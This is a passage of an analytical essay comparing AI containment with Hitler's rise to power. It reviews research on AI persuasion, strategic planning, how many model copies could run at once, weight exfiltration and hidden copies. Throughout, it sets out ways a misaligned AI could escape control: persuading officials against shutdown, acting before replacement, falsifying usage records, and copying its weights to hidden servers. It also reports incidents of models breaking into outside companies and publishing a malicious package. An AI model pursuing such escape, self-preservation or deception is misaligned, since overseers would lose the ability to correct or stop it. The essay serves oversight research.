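These studies show that AI models can persuade people, but not whether a skilled person would do as well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. Some of the 1,242 participants took a quiz and earned more for correct answers. Others earned more when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer pushed by Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer pushed by a human 59.9 per cent of the time. The gap was wider when the pushed answer was wrong, with rates of 45.7 per cent for Claude and 35.4 per cent for humans. Some quiz takers would have chosen the pushed answer anyway, so the gaps are more informative than the rates themselves.

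Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, they compared how well newer AI models and five groups of human persuaders could persuade 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

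| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader in the debating, tournament or public groups had an estimated effect above the AI average. In a separate trial, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

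The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast and how much it writes. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

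Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level that Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, they found no effect of either on a new decision to donate.

### From a measured effect to people changed

Actions are easier to count than changes of opinion, because a shift of ten points on a scale of agreement does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two studies with 14,779 people, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

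Suppose a campaign approaches a million people and 5 per cent of them agree to such a conversation. At the higher rate, the 50,000 conversations would produce 9,850 extra signatures (50,000 × 0.197), or about 1 per cent of the people approached. At the lower rate, they would produce 6,400. The 5 per cent is a guess, and the result depends on it as much as on the measured effect. Participants in the experiments were paid, and few voters may want to discuss politics with a machine for several minutes. If each signature were a vote, 1 per cent could decide a close election, but it would not give a party the support of a third of the electorate. An effect of 1 per cent is also at the edge of the range that Selb and Munzert found for most of Hitler's visits.

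The same arithmetic is little help in predicting how a single official would decide whether to withdraw an AI system under suspicion. The petition figure is an average over strangers, who could sign with almost no effort or risk. An official has a duty to get the decision right, colleagues who may disagree, and time to have the claims checked. The experiments also measured whether people would take a small action, whereas an official could lose their career by keeping a suspect system in use or by shutting down a useful one without good reason.

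Warning people that an AI model may be trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short notice before they talked with an AI model. The notice explained that such models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political attitudes by about half. A general warning worked about as well as one that revealed which side the model would take, so the warnings seem to help by telling people that the model may have been instructed to persuade them. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, telling people only that a message came from AI has not been found to make it less persuasive.

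An effect half as large could still influence an official, who may already want to believe the AI system. In the petition experiments, changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Instructions to argue from facts were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. If gatekeepers respond in the same way, it would be easier for an AI system to help a reluctant official keep waiting than to change a determined official's mind. Hitler's reassurances worked on Papen in June 1934, when Papen was already reluctant to break with him.

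### Where AI persuasion is already superhuman

AI persuasion is superhuman today in short written conversations with strangers about policy or charity, where AI models have on average beaten well-prepared experts at changing opinions and raising small donations. This lead depends on letting the AI write as much and as fast as it likes. An official who accepts only a one-page memo and reads it at leisure removes much of the advantage measured in the experiments. A slowed-down AI would still be a formidable advocate, since it equalled champion debaters.

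Even at full speed, the AI failed to persuade about half of the people who began opposed to the position. Of those who talked with the AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting the position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with the various groups of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians, experienced negotiators or people whom the audience already knew, and all the conversations were in writing. Claiming that an AI system could talk a trained official into leaving it in place is therefore an extrapolation, and claiming that it could talk anybody into anything is a much larger one.

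Those trials ended in May 2026, and later models may be more persuasive. The earlier experiments suggest that such gains would come more from training aimed at persuasion than from making models larger. A developer could therefore make a model more persuasive on purpose, or by accident if training rewards the model for winning users' agreement.

### Long private contact with many officials

The experiments also don't test the situation that would probably matter most for containment, in which officials consult the same AI system every day for months or years. The system could repeat an argument before the effect of the last conversation faded. Personal details made the models in the experiments little more persuasive, but those models had only a few facts about each participant, such as age, political views and a short explanation of an opinion. Years of correspondence with an official would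 provide far more information and might be more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions that still need testing.

In the quiz trials, however, which are the closest evidence available, Claude's influence weakened over ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to quiz takers finding out that Claude was unreliable, but the experiment required it to mislead them on about half the questions. A system that gave officials good advice for a year and misled them only about its own safety would give them far less reason to distrust it. By then, its standing with them might be more like Papen's with Hindenburg than like Hitler's.

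An AI system may also influence a decision without arguing for anything. If it summarises the reports and drafts the options, it affects which facts an official sees, much as control of radio affected what Germans heard in 1933. Warning officials about persuasion may help less in this case, because they do not notice any attempt to persuade them. The remedy is a separate source of information, such as staff who read the original reports or an outside evaluator who reports directly to the decision-makers.

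Private conversations are easier to check with an AI system than with a politician. Hitler could tell Papen one thing in private and tell somebody else another without leaving a record. An organisation can record every conversation its AI system has with its officials and compare what the system told each of them. These records protect the officials only if somebody reads them without relying on the same system to summarise them.

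How much a persuasive system gains from talking to many officials at once depends on how many of them must agree before anyone can act. Suppose that five officials decide independently whether to withdraw the system, and that it lowers each one's chance of favouring withdrawal from 70 to 60 per cent. The chance of withdrawal then falls from 84 to 68 per cent if a majority must agree, from 17 to 8 per cent if all five must agree, and from 99.8 to 99.0 per cent if any one of them can order it alone.

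Letting any one official order a shutdown makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely. The calculation also overstates the benefit of this rule, because the five officials would not be fully independent. They might all have heard the same argument from the same system, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation that it is right.

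## How well AI systems plan against opponents

A persuasive AI system would still have to choose whom to approach and when. Strategic planning here means choosing a long series of actions while others try to stop you. Writing a large program also takes a long series of actions, but usually nobody is trying to stop the programmer.

People trying to keep an opponent from taking power cannot block every route to it, so they rely partly on the opponent making mistakes. Hitler's first attempt to seize power failed largely because of mistakes he made.

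### The failed putsch of 1923

On the evening of 8 November 1923, Hitler and his armed followers took over a meeting in a Munich beer hall. At gunpoint, the three men who then ran Bavaria agreed to join him in a march on Berlin. They were state commissioner Gustav von Kahr, army commander Otto von Lossow and police chief Hans von Seisser. Hitler then left to deal with trouble at a barracks, and his ally Erich Ludendorff, a retired general, let the three men go because they had given their word. Overnight they turned the army and police against the coup. The next day police gunfire broke up a march of about 2,000 of Hitler's supporters.

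A better planner would have kept the three men in the hall, or waited until he had police or soldiers of his own. These errors kept Hitler out of power for nine more years, but he learned from them. In 1933 he had a Nazi in charge of the Prussian police before he moved against his conservative partners.

Small improvements in judgement can greatly increase the chance of completing a long plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A planner who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the plan 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A planner who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete it 90 per cent of the time. Real plans can survive some failed steps, as Hitler's career shows, but a slightly better planner might not make the blunder that its opponents are counting on.

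### Why an AI system might plan better than any person

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as a search for the sequence of actions most likely to succeed. A chess program can search explicitly by examining a tree of possible moves, or a trained network can propose a good move at once. More computing power generally produces better solutions, though a plan can succeed without being the best possible one.

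On this view, human planners are limited mostly by how many possible plans they can search. A politician may know the army well and the law badly, while a general AI model has learned from writing about both. Bengio and colleagues argue that this breadth also lets a model reason by analogy between fields. A person can think through a handful of plans in an evening, whereas an AI system could draft thousands and work out an opponent's likely response to each. It might also predict its opponents better. Hitler misread Kahr, but a system with access to years of an official's correspondence might not misread that official.

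Bengio and colleagues compare a superintelligence with a top chess program, which people know will win even though they can't foresee its moves. They conclude that people could not anticipate how a superintelligence would escape control, and that any countermeasure might prove useless.

The comparison with chess assumes much of what it is meant to prove. A chess program sees the whole board, knows the rules exactly, has practised on an enormous number of games and starts with as many pieces as its opponent. With enough extra pieces, a competent club player would beat any program. The people trying to contain an AI system start with a similar advantage because they have most of the resources, including the computers, the police and the law. No one knows how much planning skill an AI system would need to overcome that advantage.

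In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought that leading systems could plan effectively only fairly few steps ahead. They cited tests in which AI matched good programmers on tasks lasting a few hours but fell behind on longer ones. Since a plan to take control would probably be long and complex, one safeguard they suggested was to limit how far ahead systems plan.

They also describe how a system might be pushed into a mistake. A system that expects its developers to replace it could have reason to act at once, even if it isn't confident that its plan will work. Hitler was under similar pressure in 1923, when his followers were growing impatient and he feared that the Bavarian leaders would act without him. Developers could fake such a deadline to see what a system does, though Bengio and colleagues would want extreme care in any experiment of this kind. The experiment would also work less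 well on a model that recognises tests.

### The length of tasks that agents can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the best-known measure of how demanding a task AI agents can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

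p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent is more reliable on shorter tasks. If b is 1, for example, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours has at least an 80 per cent chance of success only on tasks of 10 hours or less.

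A horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent spends on them, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also hides how much an agent's results vary among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

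From 2019 to 2025, the length of the tasks that the best models could finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

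The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

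Models do worse when no program can check the answer. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

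Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's numbers imply a horizon of about 27 hours based on benchmark scores and about 12 minutes based on OpenAI's internal use.

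The two sets of tasks differ, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, political manoeuvring is more like messy office work than like a self-contained programming task.

### Unfamiliar games and research experiments

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can plan in an unfamiliar setting. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 per cent for the model of the same name.

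The rise from under 1 per cent took about six months. But no opponent in these games tries to stop the player, and the rules do not change when the player is about to win.

Research planning is closer to strategy, because each experiment uses part of a limited budget and the planner has to learn from the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems. Each planner had 40 hours on a single powerful chip. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so the test measured only how well the planners chose and interpreted experiments. The study compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

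Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results still doubles about every 14.6 months.

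None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. Neither did the human experts' solutions, so the lack of novelty reflects the tasks more than a difference between models and people. A clearer weakness was in accounting for chance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real, while the best human planners first measured how much results varied from run to run and then ignored improvements smaller than that.

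### Contests against opponents

AI programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go for years, but researchers found a weakness in one of the strongest Go programs by training a second program to look for one. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine used this weakness to win 14 of 15 games against the Go program. Pelrine slowly surrounded a large group of its stones, and it did not respond until it was too late. An AI system can therefore be far better than people on average and still lose to an opponent who has had the chance to study it, and restrainers have that chance if they can test the system.

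The board game Diplomacy is a better model of politics. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program built for Diplomacy. Its result was strong but not superhuman, and the games were short, with five minutes of negotiation per turn.

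Tests of general models in war games and negotiation have mostly set AI against AI. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. The models tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about what the other side believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, which gives little reason to trust the models' judgement. In a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Such trials can show how models behave and which tactics work on other models, but not whether a model would outmanoeuvre an experienced minister.

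### From these tests to political strategy

| Contest | Opponents | Hidden information | When the planner learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | None | Little | At the end of the task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | None | The rules, at first | During the game |
| TasteVal | None | The final test score | Usually within minutes of an experiment |
| Chess and Go | One | None | At the end of the game |
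| Diplomacy | Six | Private talks and planned moves | Every turn |
| Taking power from restrainers | Many, and they may change | Most of what matters | After months or years, if at all |

Slow feedback makes political skill hard to learn by practice. If a strategy succeeds 60 per cent of the time, it takes roughly 200 attempts to be fairly confident that it beats an even chance. A program can play 200 games against itself almost immediately, but a political contest that lasts a year provides only one attempt. An AI system could instead learn from history or rehearse in simulation, but chance affects many historical outcomes, and the value of a simulation depends on how accurately it models the people in it.

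Much of what decides a political contest is also secret. Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933 depended on a few private conversations and on what President Hindenburg, then 85, would accept. Thinking longer cannot reveal facts that nobody wrote down. An AI system that reads everybody's email would know far more than an outsider, so access to information matters at least as much as planning skill.

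No benchmark measures how well AI systems manoeuvre against alert people over several years. Accidents during testing provide a little evidence, and so far they show poor strategic judgement. The Claude models that broke into outside companies misread clear signs that their surroundings were real, which is a more basic error than Hitler's misjudgement of Kahr.

Similar doubts about mathematics and software did not last long. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, after helping to solve long-standing open problems. Forecasters who measured how well models work without writing out their reasoning had expected them to manage 30-minute tasks this way by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the model could probably already manage tasks of 15 to 40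 minutes.

Developers can reward a model for success in mathematics and software millions of times, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This difference alone would leave AI systems far behind in political planning, but it is not the only factor.

A small experiment in *TasteVal* suggests that it might not lag indefinitely. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to invent their own measure of progress. This roughly halved the efficiency of both an older and a newer model, but the newer one kept its large lead, and the results gave no sign that progress was slower when feedback was unclear. With only four problems and two models, neither drop was statistically significant, and even the altered problems were much tidier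 than those in politics.

### How much superhuman planning is proven

By December 2026, AI systems had planned better than the best human players in board games with fixed rules and had chosen short research experiments more efficiently than experts. Agents could also carry out long software tasks, which require planning but involve no opponent. No test has confirmed that such systems could outmanoeuvre alert officials for years. The pace of progress makes that a reasonable assumption for systems a few years away, but it is a larger assumption that they could do so from a weak starting position.

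An AI system might not need superhuman planning to escape containment. Hitler was a fallible planner both in 1923, when his coup failed, and in 1933, when he took power. He succeeded the second time because he had learned some patience and the people who were supposed to restrain him, such as Franz von Papen, were reluctant to act. If an AI system's overseers were similarly reluctant, it could escape by planning only as well as a capable politician.

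People containing an AI system can make it harder for the system to plan against them. Bengio and colleagues propose short planning horizons, which would mean giving a system brief, separate tasks and no lasting notes of its own. This would make it somewhat less useful. Those containing the system can also change their shutdown arrangements without notice and keep them out of any files it can read. Kahr, Lossow and Seisser defeated Hitler's 1923 coup because he did not know what they would do once they left the beer hall.

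## How many copies of an AI system can act at once

A human leader can be in only one place at a time. Hitler's hostages in the 1923 coup went free after he left the beer hall. In the April 1932 campaign, he made only 21 appearances even though he travelled by aeroplane.

A leader also has to sleep. When Allied troops landed in Normandy on the morning of 6 June 1944, Hitler was in bed, and his staff did not wake him. Two armoured divisions in reserve needed his permission to join the battle, and he gave it only that afternoon.

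Leaders therefore delegate almost everything. Deputies misunderstand orders, look after their own careers and talk to other people, which gives people trying to contain the leader weaknesses to exploit and witnesses to question.

An AI model can run as many copies at once as the available hardware supports. The copies all start with the same abilities and can work day and night. Information one copy gains does not automatically reach the others, so they have to exchange messages or share files, which people trying to contain them may be able to read. Running many copies also does not mean they would cooperate against their users.

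### From computing power to a number of instances

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of instances that can run at once is

N = T / r

where T is the number of tokens per second that the available hardware can produce, and r is the number that one instance produces.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that two types of Nvidia chip could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second in late 2025. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the estimate assumes that they all ran Kimi K2.6, a capable open model. Epoch calculated how fast the chips could do the arithmetic and move the data, then lowered the result to fit 111 measured runs. Users of leading models typically received 30 to 60 tokens per second. If each instance generated 50 tokens per second, the chips could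 run between 10 million and 400 million instances at once.

| Tokens read before writing 1,000 | Total output in late 2025 (tokens per second) | Instances in late 2025 | Instances a year later, at 3.4 times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million | 1.4 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million | 410 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million | 34 million |

The range is so wide because the number of instances depends on how much text each one has to process. Before a model writes anything, the chips process its instructions, any documents and its own earlier work. They store a record of this text in memory and reread it for every new token. More text requires more arithmetic and memory for each instance, so fewer instances fit on the same chips. Increasing the input 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts total output 40-fold.

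Coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. An instance carrying out a long plan against those trying to restrain it would also need to keep track of a lot of information, so the lower rows of the table are a better guide to how many copies could act at once.

The last column uses Epoch's estimate that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and length of text. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run agents grew faster than this, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At Li's rate, the range a year later would be 46 million to 1.8 billion instances. Epoch expects that pace to slow.

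Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once on the chips manufactured from 2025 through 2027. They estimated the number of chips from forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result for today's best models as 33 million to 171 million agents. Running continuously, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The most capable models need more hardware per instance, so the same chips could run more agents with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 1.9 billion.

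### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the blog Cold Takes. He argued that whoever built the first human-level AI system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies.

The argument relies on training being far more expensive than running. Karnofsky assumed a system built in about 2036 that took 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives the total running time that the same computation would buy:

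10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky wrote that several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

This early estimate took both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that tried to forecast such systems years ahead. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. With that figure, the same division gives only about 160,000 copies for a year. But models can also need much less computation to run than Karnofsky assumed. By Epoch's formula, Kimi K2.6 needs roughly 3 trillion operations per second to write 50 tokens per second, about a thirtieth of Karnofsky's figure, though reading its input adds to this.

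Others have since made the same argument with smaller numbers. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words per second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a developer cannot use the same computers to run millions of copies and train the next model at the same time. This limit matters less for containment than for forecasts in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, because a misaligned system might use the computers to run copies of itself instead of training a successor.

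Critics of Karnofsky's essay also doubt that anyone could manage so many copies. Someone would have to decide what each copy should do, in what order, and who would check the results. More powerful AI systems might do some of this managing, but they would face a similar problem. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

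The critics also reply that the argument doesn't need such numbers, and Karnofsky partly agrees in the essay. He considers a world in which people deliberately run few AI systems. A single one might still break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit human helpers, earn money and rent more computers.

A rough calculation supports the critics. If 10,000 officials and managers could restrict an AI system, and it assigned ten instances to each of them around the clock, it would need 100,000 instances, or 1 per cent of the lowest figure in the table. In 1933 Hitler needed only two other Nazis in the cabinet, and beyond some point further copies of an AI system would likewise have little to do.

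### What one system could command

Any one AI model runs on only some of the world's chips. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. OpenAI split its share about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

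Suppose that OpenAI had 12 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and used half of that to serve users. If all AI chips performed as well as the Nvidia chips in the table, it could have run between 1.5 million and 60 million instances of a model like Kimi K2.6. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 7 million human workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch called the calculation speculative, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do.

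A developer can also use its hardware to run fewer, faster copies, so the number of copies does not fully measure how much work a system can do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 per cent of its computing power. The forecast assumes rapid improvements in efficiency that may not arrive on time.

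Most instances that serve users are busy with those users' work. Epoch AI found signs that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, so spare capacity may be scarce. To run a million instances for its own purposes, a misaligned system would probably have to take computers from paying customers, who would complain, or from researchers waiting to use them.

Karnofsky suggested that AI systems might exploit security holes in a company's servers to make it look as though every copy was working for the company when some were doing their own work. Having many copies would be far from enough for this, because the system would also have to falsify records without anybody comparing them with the work that customers received.

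### Why hardware helps the restrainers

Every running instance needs chips, electricity and a building. The world's AI chips together need more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Running more instances takes more power, so Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, rates systems by how many agents they can run per megawatt. A system with millions of instances would therefore be hard to hide in an ordinary office.

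People trying to contain an AI system would know where much of this hardware is. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Researchers can identify the largest sites, such as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The US and Chinese governments therefore have legal authority over most of the world's AI chips, though they might not agree on when to use it.

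Instances are also easier to stop than one might expect from their number, because many share the same machines. The chips in the table sit in about 48,000 racks of 72 chips each, so 400 million instances would average about 8,000 per rack. Cutting the power to a rack would stop all the instances on it at once, whereas police have no comparable way to stop 8,000 of a leader's followers.

The developer may not be the only one with access to that switch. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a developer hesitated or its own controls failed, the cloud company could still cut the power. But it would need a reason to act against a large customer, and someone outside the developer would have to know that something was wrong.

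A developer can normally count its instances from the records it keeps to bill customers and allocate scarce chips. If those records are unreliable, electricity use provides a separate check. It can show that chips are working when they should be idle, though not what they are working on.

Shutting everything down at once also stops useful work. A hospital, a bank and a misaligned agent might all be using the same rack of servers. If the people trying to contain the system can identify the dangerous instances, they can stop only those. Otherwise, they have to choose between a disruptive general shutdown and leaving some dangerous instances running, which makes it harder to decide to act.

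### One arrest or every copy

Restrainers lose much of this advantage if somebody, or the model itself, copies the weights to computers the developer does not run. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Three of Nvidia's GB200 chips have enough memory to hold them. A machine that small could run only a few instances, but it would be much harder to find than a data centre.

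To arrest Mussolini, the Italian king's police had to detain only one person, and they knew where he would be. A leader who goes into hiding gives up much of his influence, because he can no longer appear in public or meet his colleagues easily. A hidden copy of an AI model can send the same messages from a rented server as from its developer's data centre. To remove the model completely, people have to find every copy, including any that nobody is running.

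Even a very good search can miss some copies. If restrainers have a 95 per cent chance of finding each hidden copy, and each search is independent, they have about a 36 per cent chance of finding all of 20 copies (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 100 copies, the chance is less than 1 per cent. Real searches would not be independent, because one copy's payments or messages might lead investigators to the others, and a hiding method that worked for one copy might work for all of them.

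Many instances could also keep running if a small part of the world's hardware were missed. Only 0.1 per cent of the chips in the table could run between 10,000 and 400,000 hidden instances. Large numbers of chips sometimes go untracked. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips.

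Karnofsky took little comfort in the option of unplugging servers, because AI systems could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting computers for them, so the hardware would officially belong to humans. They could also spread over many sites and hide on computers whose owners suspected nothing. Karnofsky described these scenarios as speculative, and they assume that many AI systems are already working together against people.

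Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that spread to computers the model's developer did not control. This is some evidence that an AI system could do part of what it would need to do to copy itself to outside computers. But the package was not a copy of the model. To copy the weights, a model would have to get past whatever protects them, move a far larger file and find suitable chips to run on.

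Hidden copies would also start with far fewer resources than the system had before. They would need electricity and a way to pay for it, and they would have lost access to the developer's customers and data. People trying to contain the system might therefore succeed without finding every copy, if they kept the remaining ones from getting much hardware. They would have to keep doing this for as long as any copy survived, whereas police who have arrested a leader have only one prisoner to guard.

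Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and in mid-2026 the best of these models were only about four months behind the leading closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If such a model turned out to be misaligned, its developer could not withdraw it, and no government could be sure of finding every copy. People trying to contain the model could still try to control the large groups of chips that anyone would need to run many copies at once.

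## Whether an AI system would face rivals, as leaders do

People trying to remove a leader often find allies in his own camp, because some of those he depends on would gain from his fall. In December 1932 the German chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher, looked for such an ally against Hitler. He offered the vice-chancellorship to Gregor Strasser, who ran the Nazi Party's organisation, hoping to split the party. Strasser quarrelled with Hitler and resigned his party posts, but he did not lead a revolt, and Hitler became chancellor within eight weeks.

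If all the instances of an AI system had the same goals, none of them would accept an offer like Schleicher's. People trying to contain the system would then lose the help of internal rivals, which has ended the careers of many dictators.

### How often insiders remove leaders

When leaders lose office outside the rules, insiders remove them more often than crowds, assassins or foreign armies do. Most of these irregular exits are coups, which are carried out by people who already hold power inside the state, usually in the armed forces. Coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, or about 66 per cent, in Archigos, a dataset of national leaders compiled by Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that the share was also roughly two-thirds among dictators alone.

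These figures describe how leaders fell and don't measure how likely any one leader was to fall. Between 1945 and 2015, about 51 per cent of leaders who came to power irregularly left irregularly, compared with 14 per cent of those who, like Hitler, took office by the rules. The lower figure includes many democratic leaders who lost elections, so it understates the danger to a dictator.

Insiders who stage a coup also have a strong reason to prevent a comeback, because they usually want power for themselves and a deposed leader who remains free could organise against them. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 80 per cent of leaders who lost office irregularly suffered exile, jail or death, compared with about 8 per cent of those who left by the rules. Goemans also argues that defeat in war makes a coup more attractive, because officers fear for their careers and the leader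 looks incompetent. Mussolini's fall in 1943 fits this argument.

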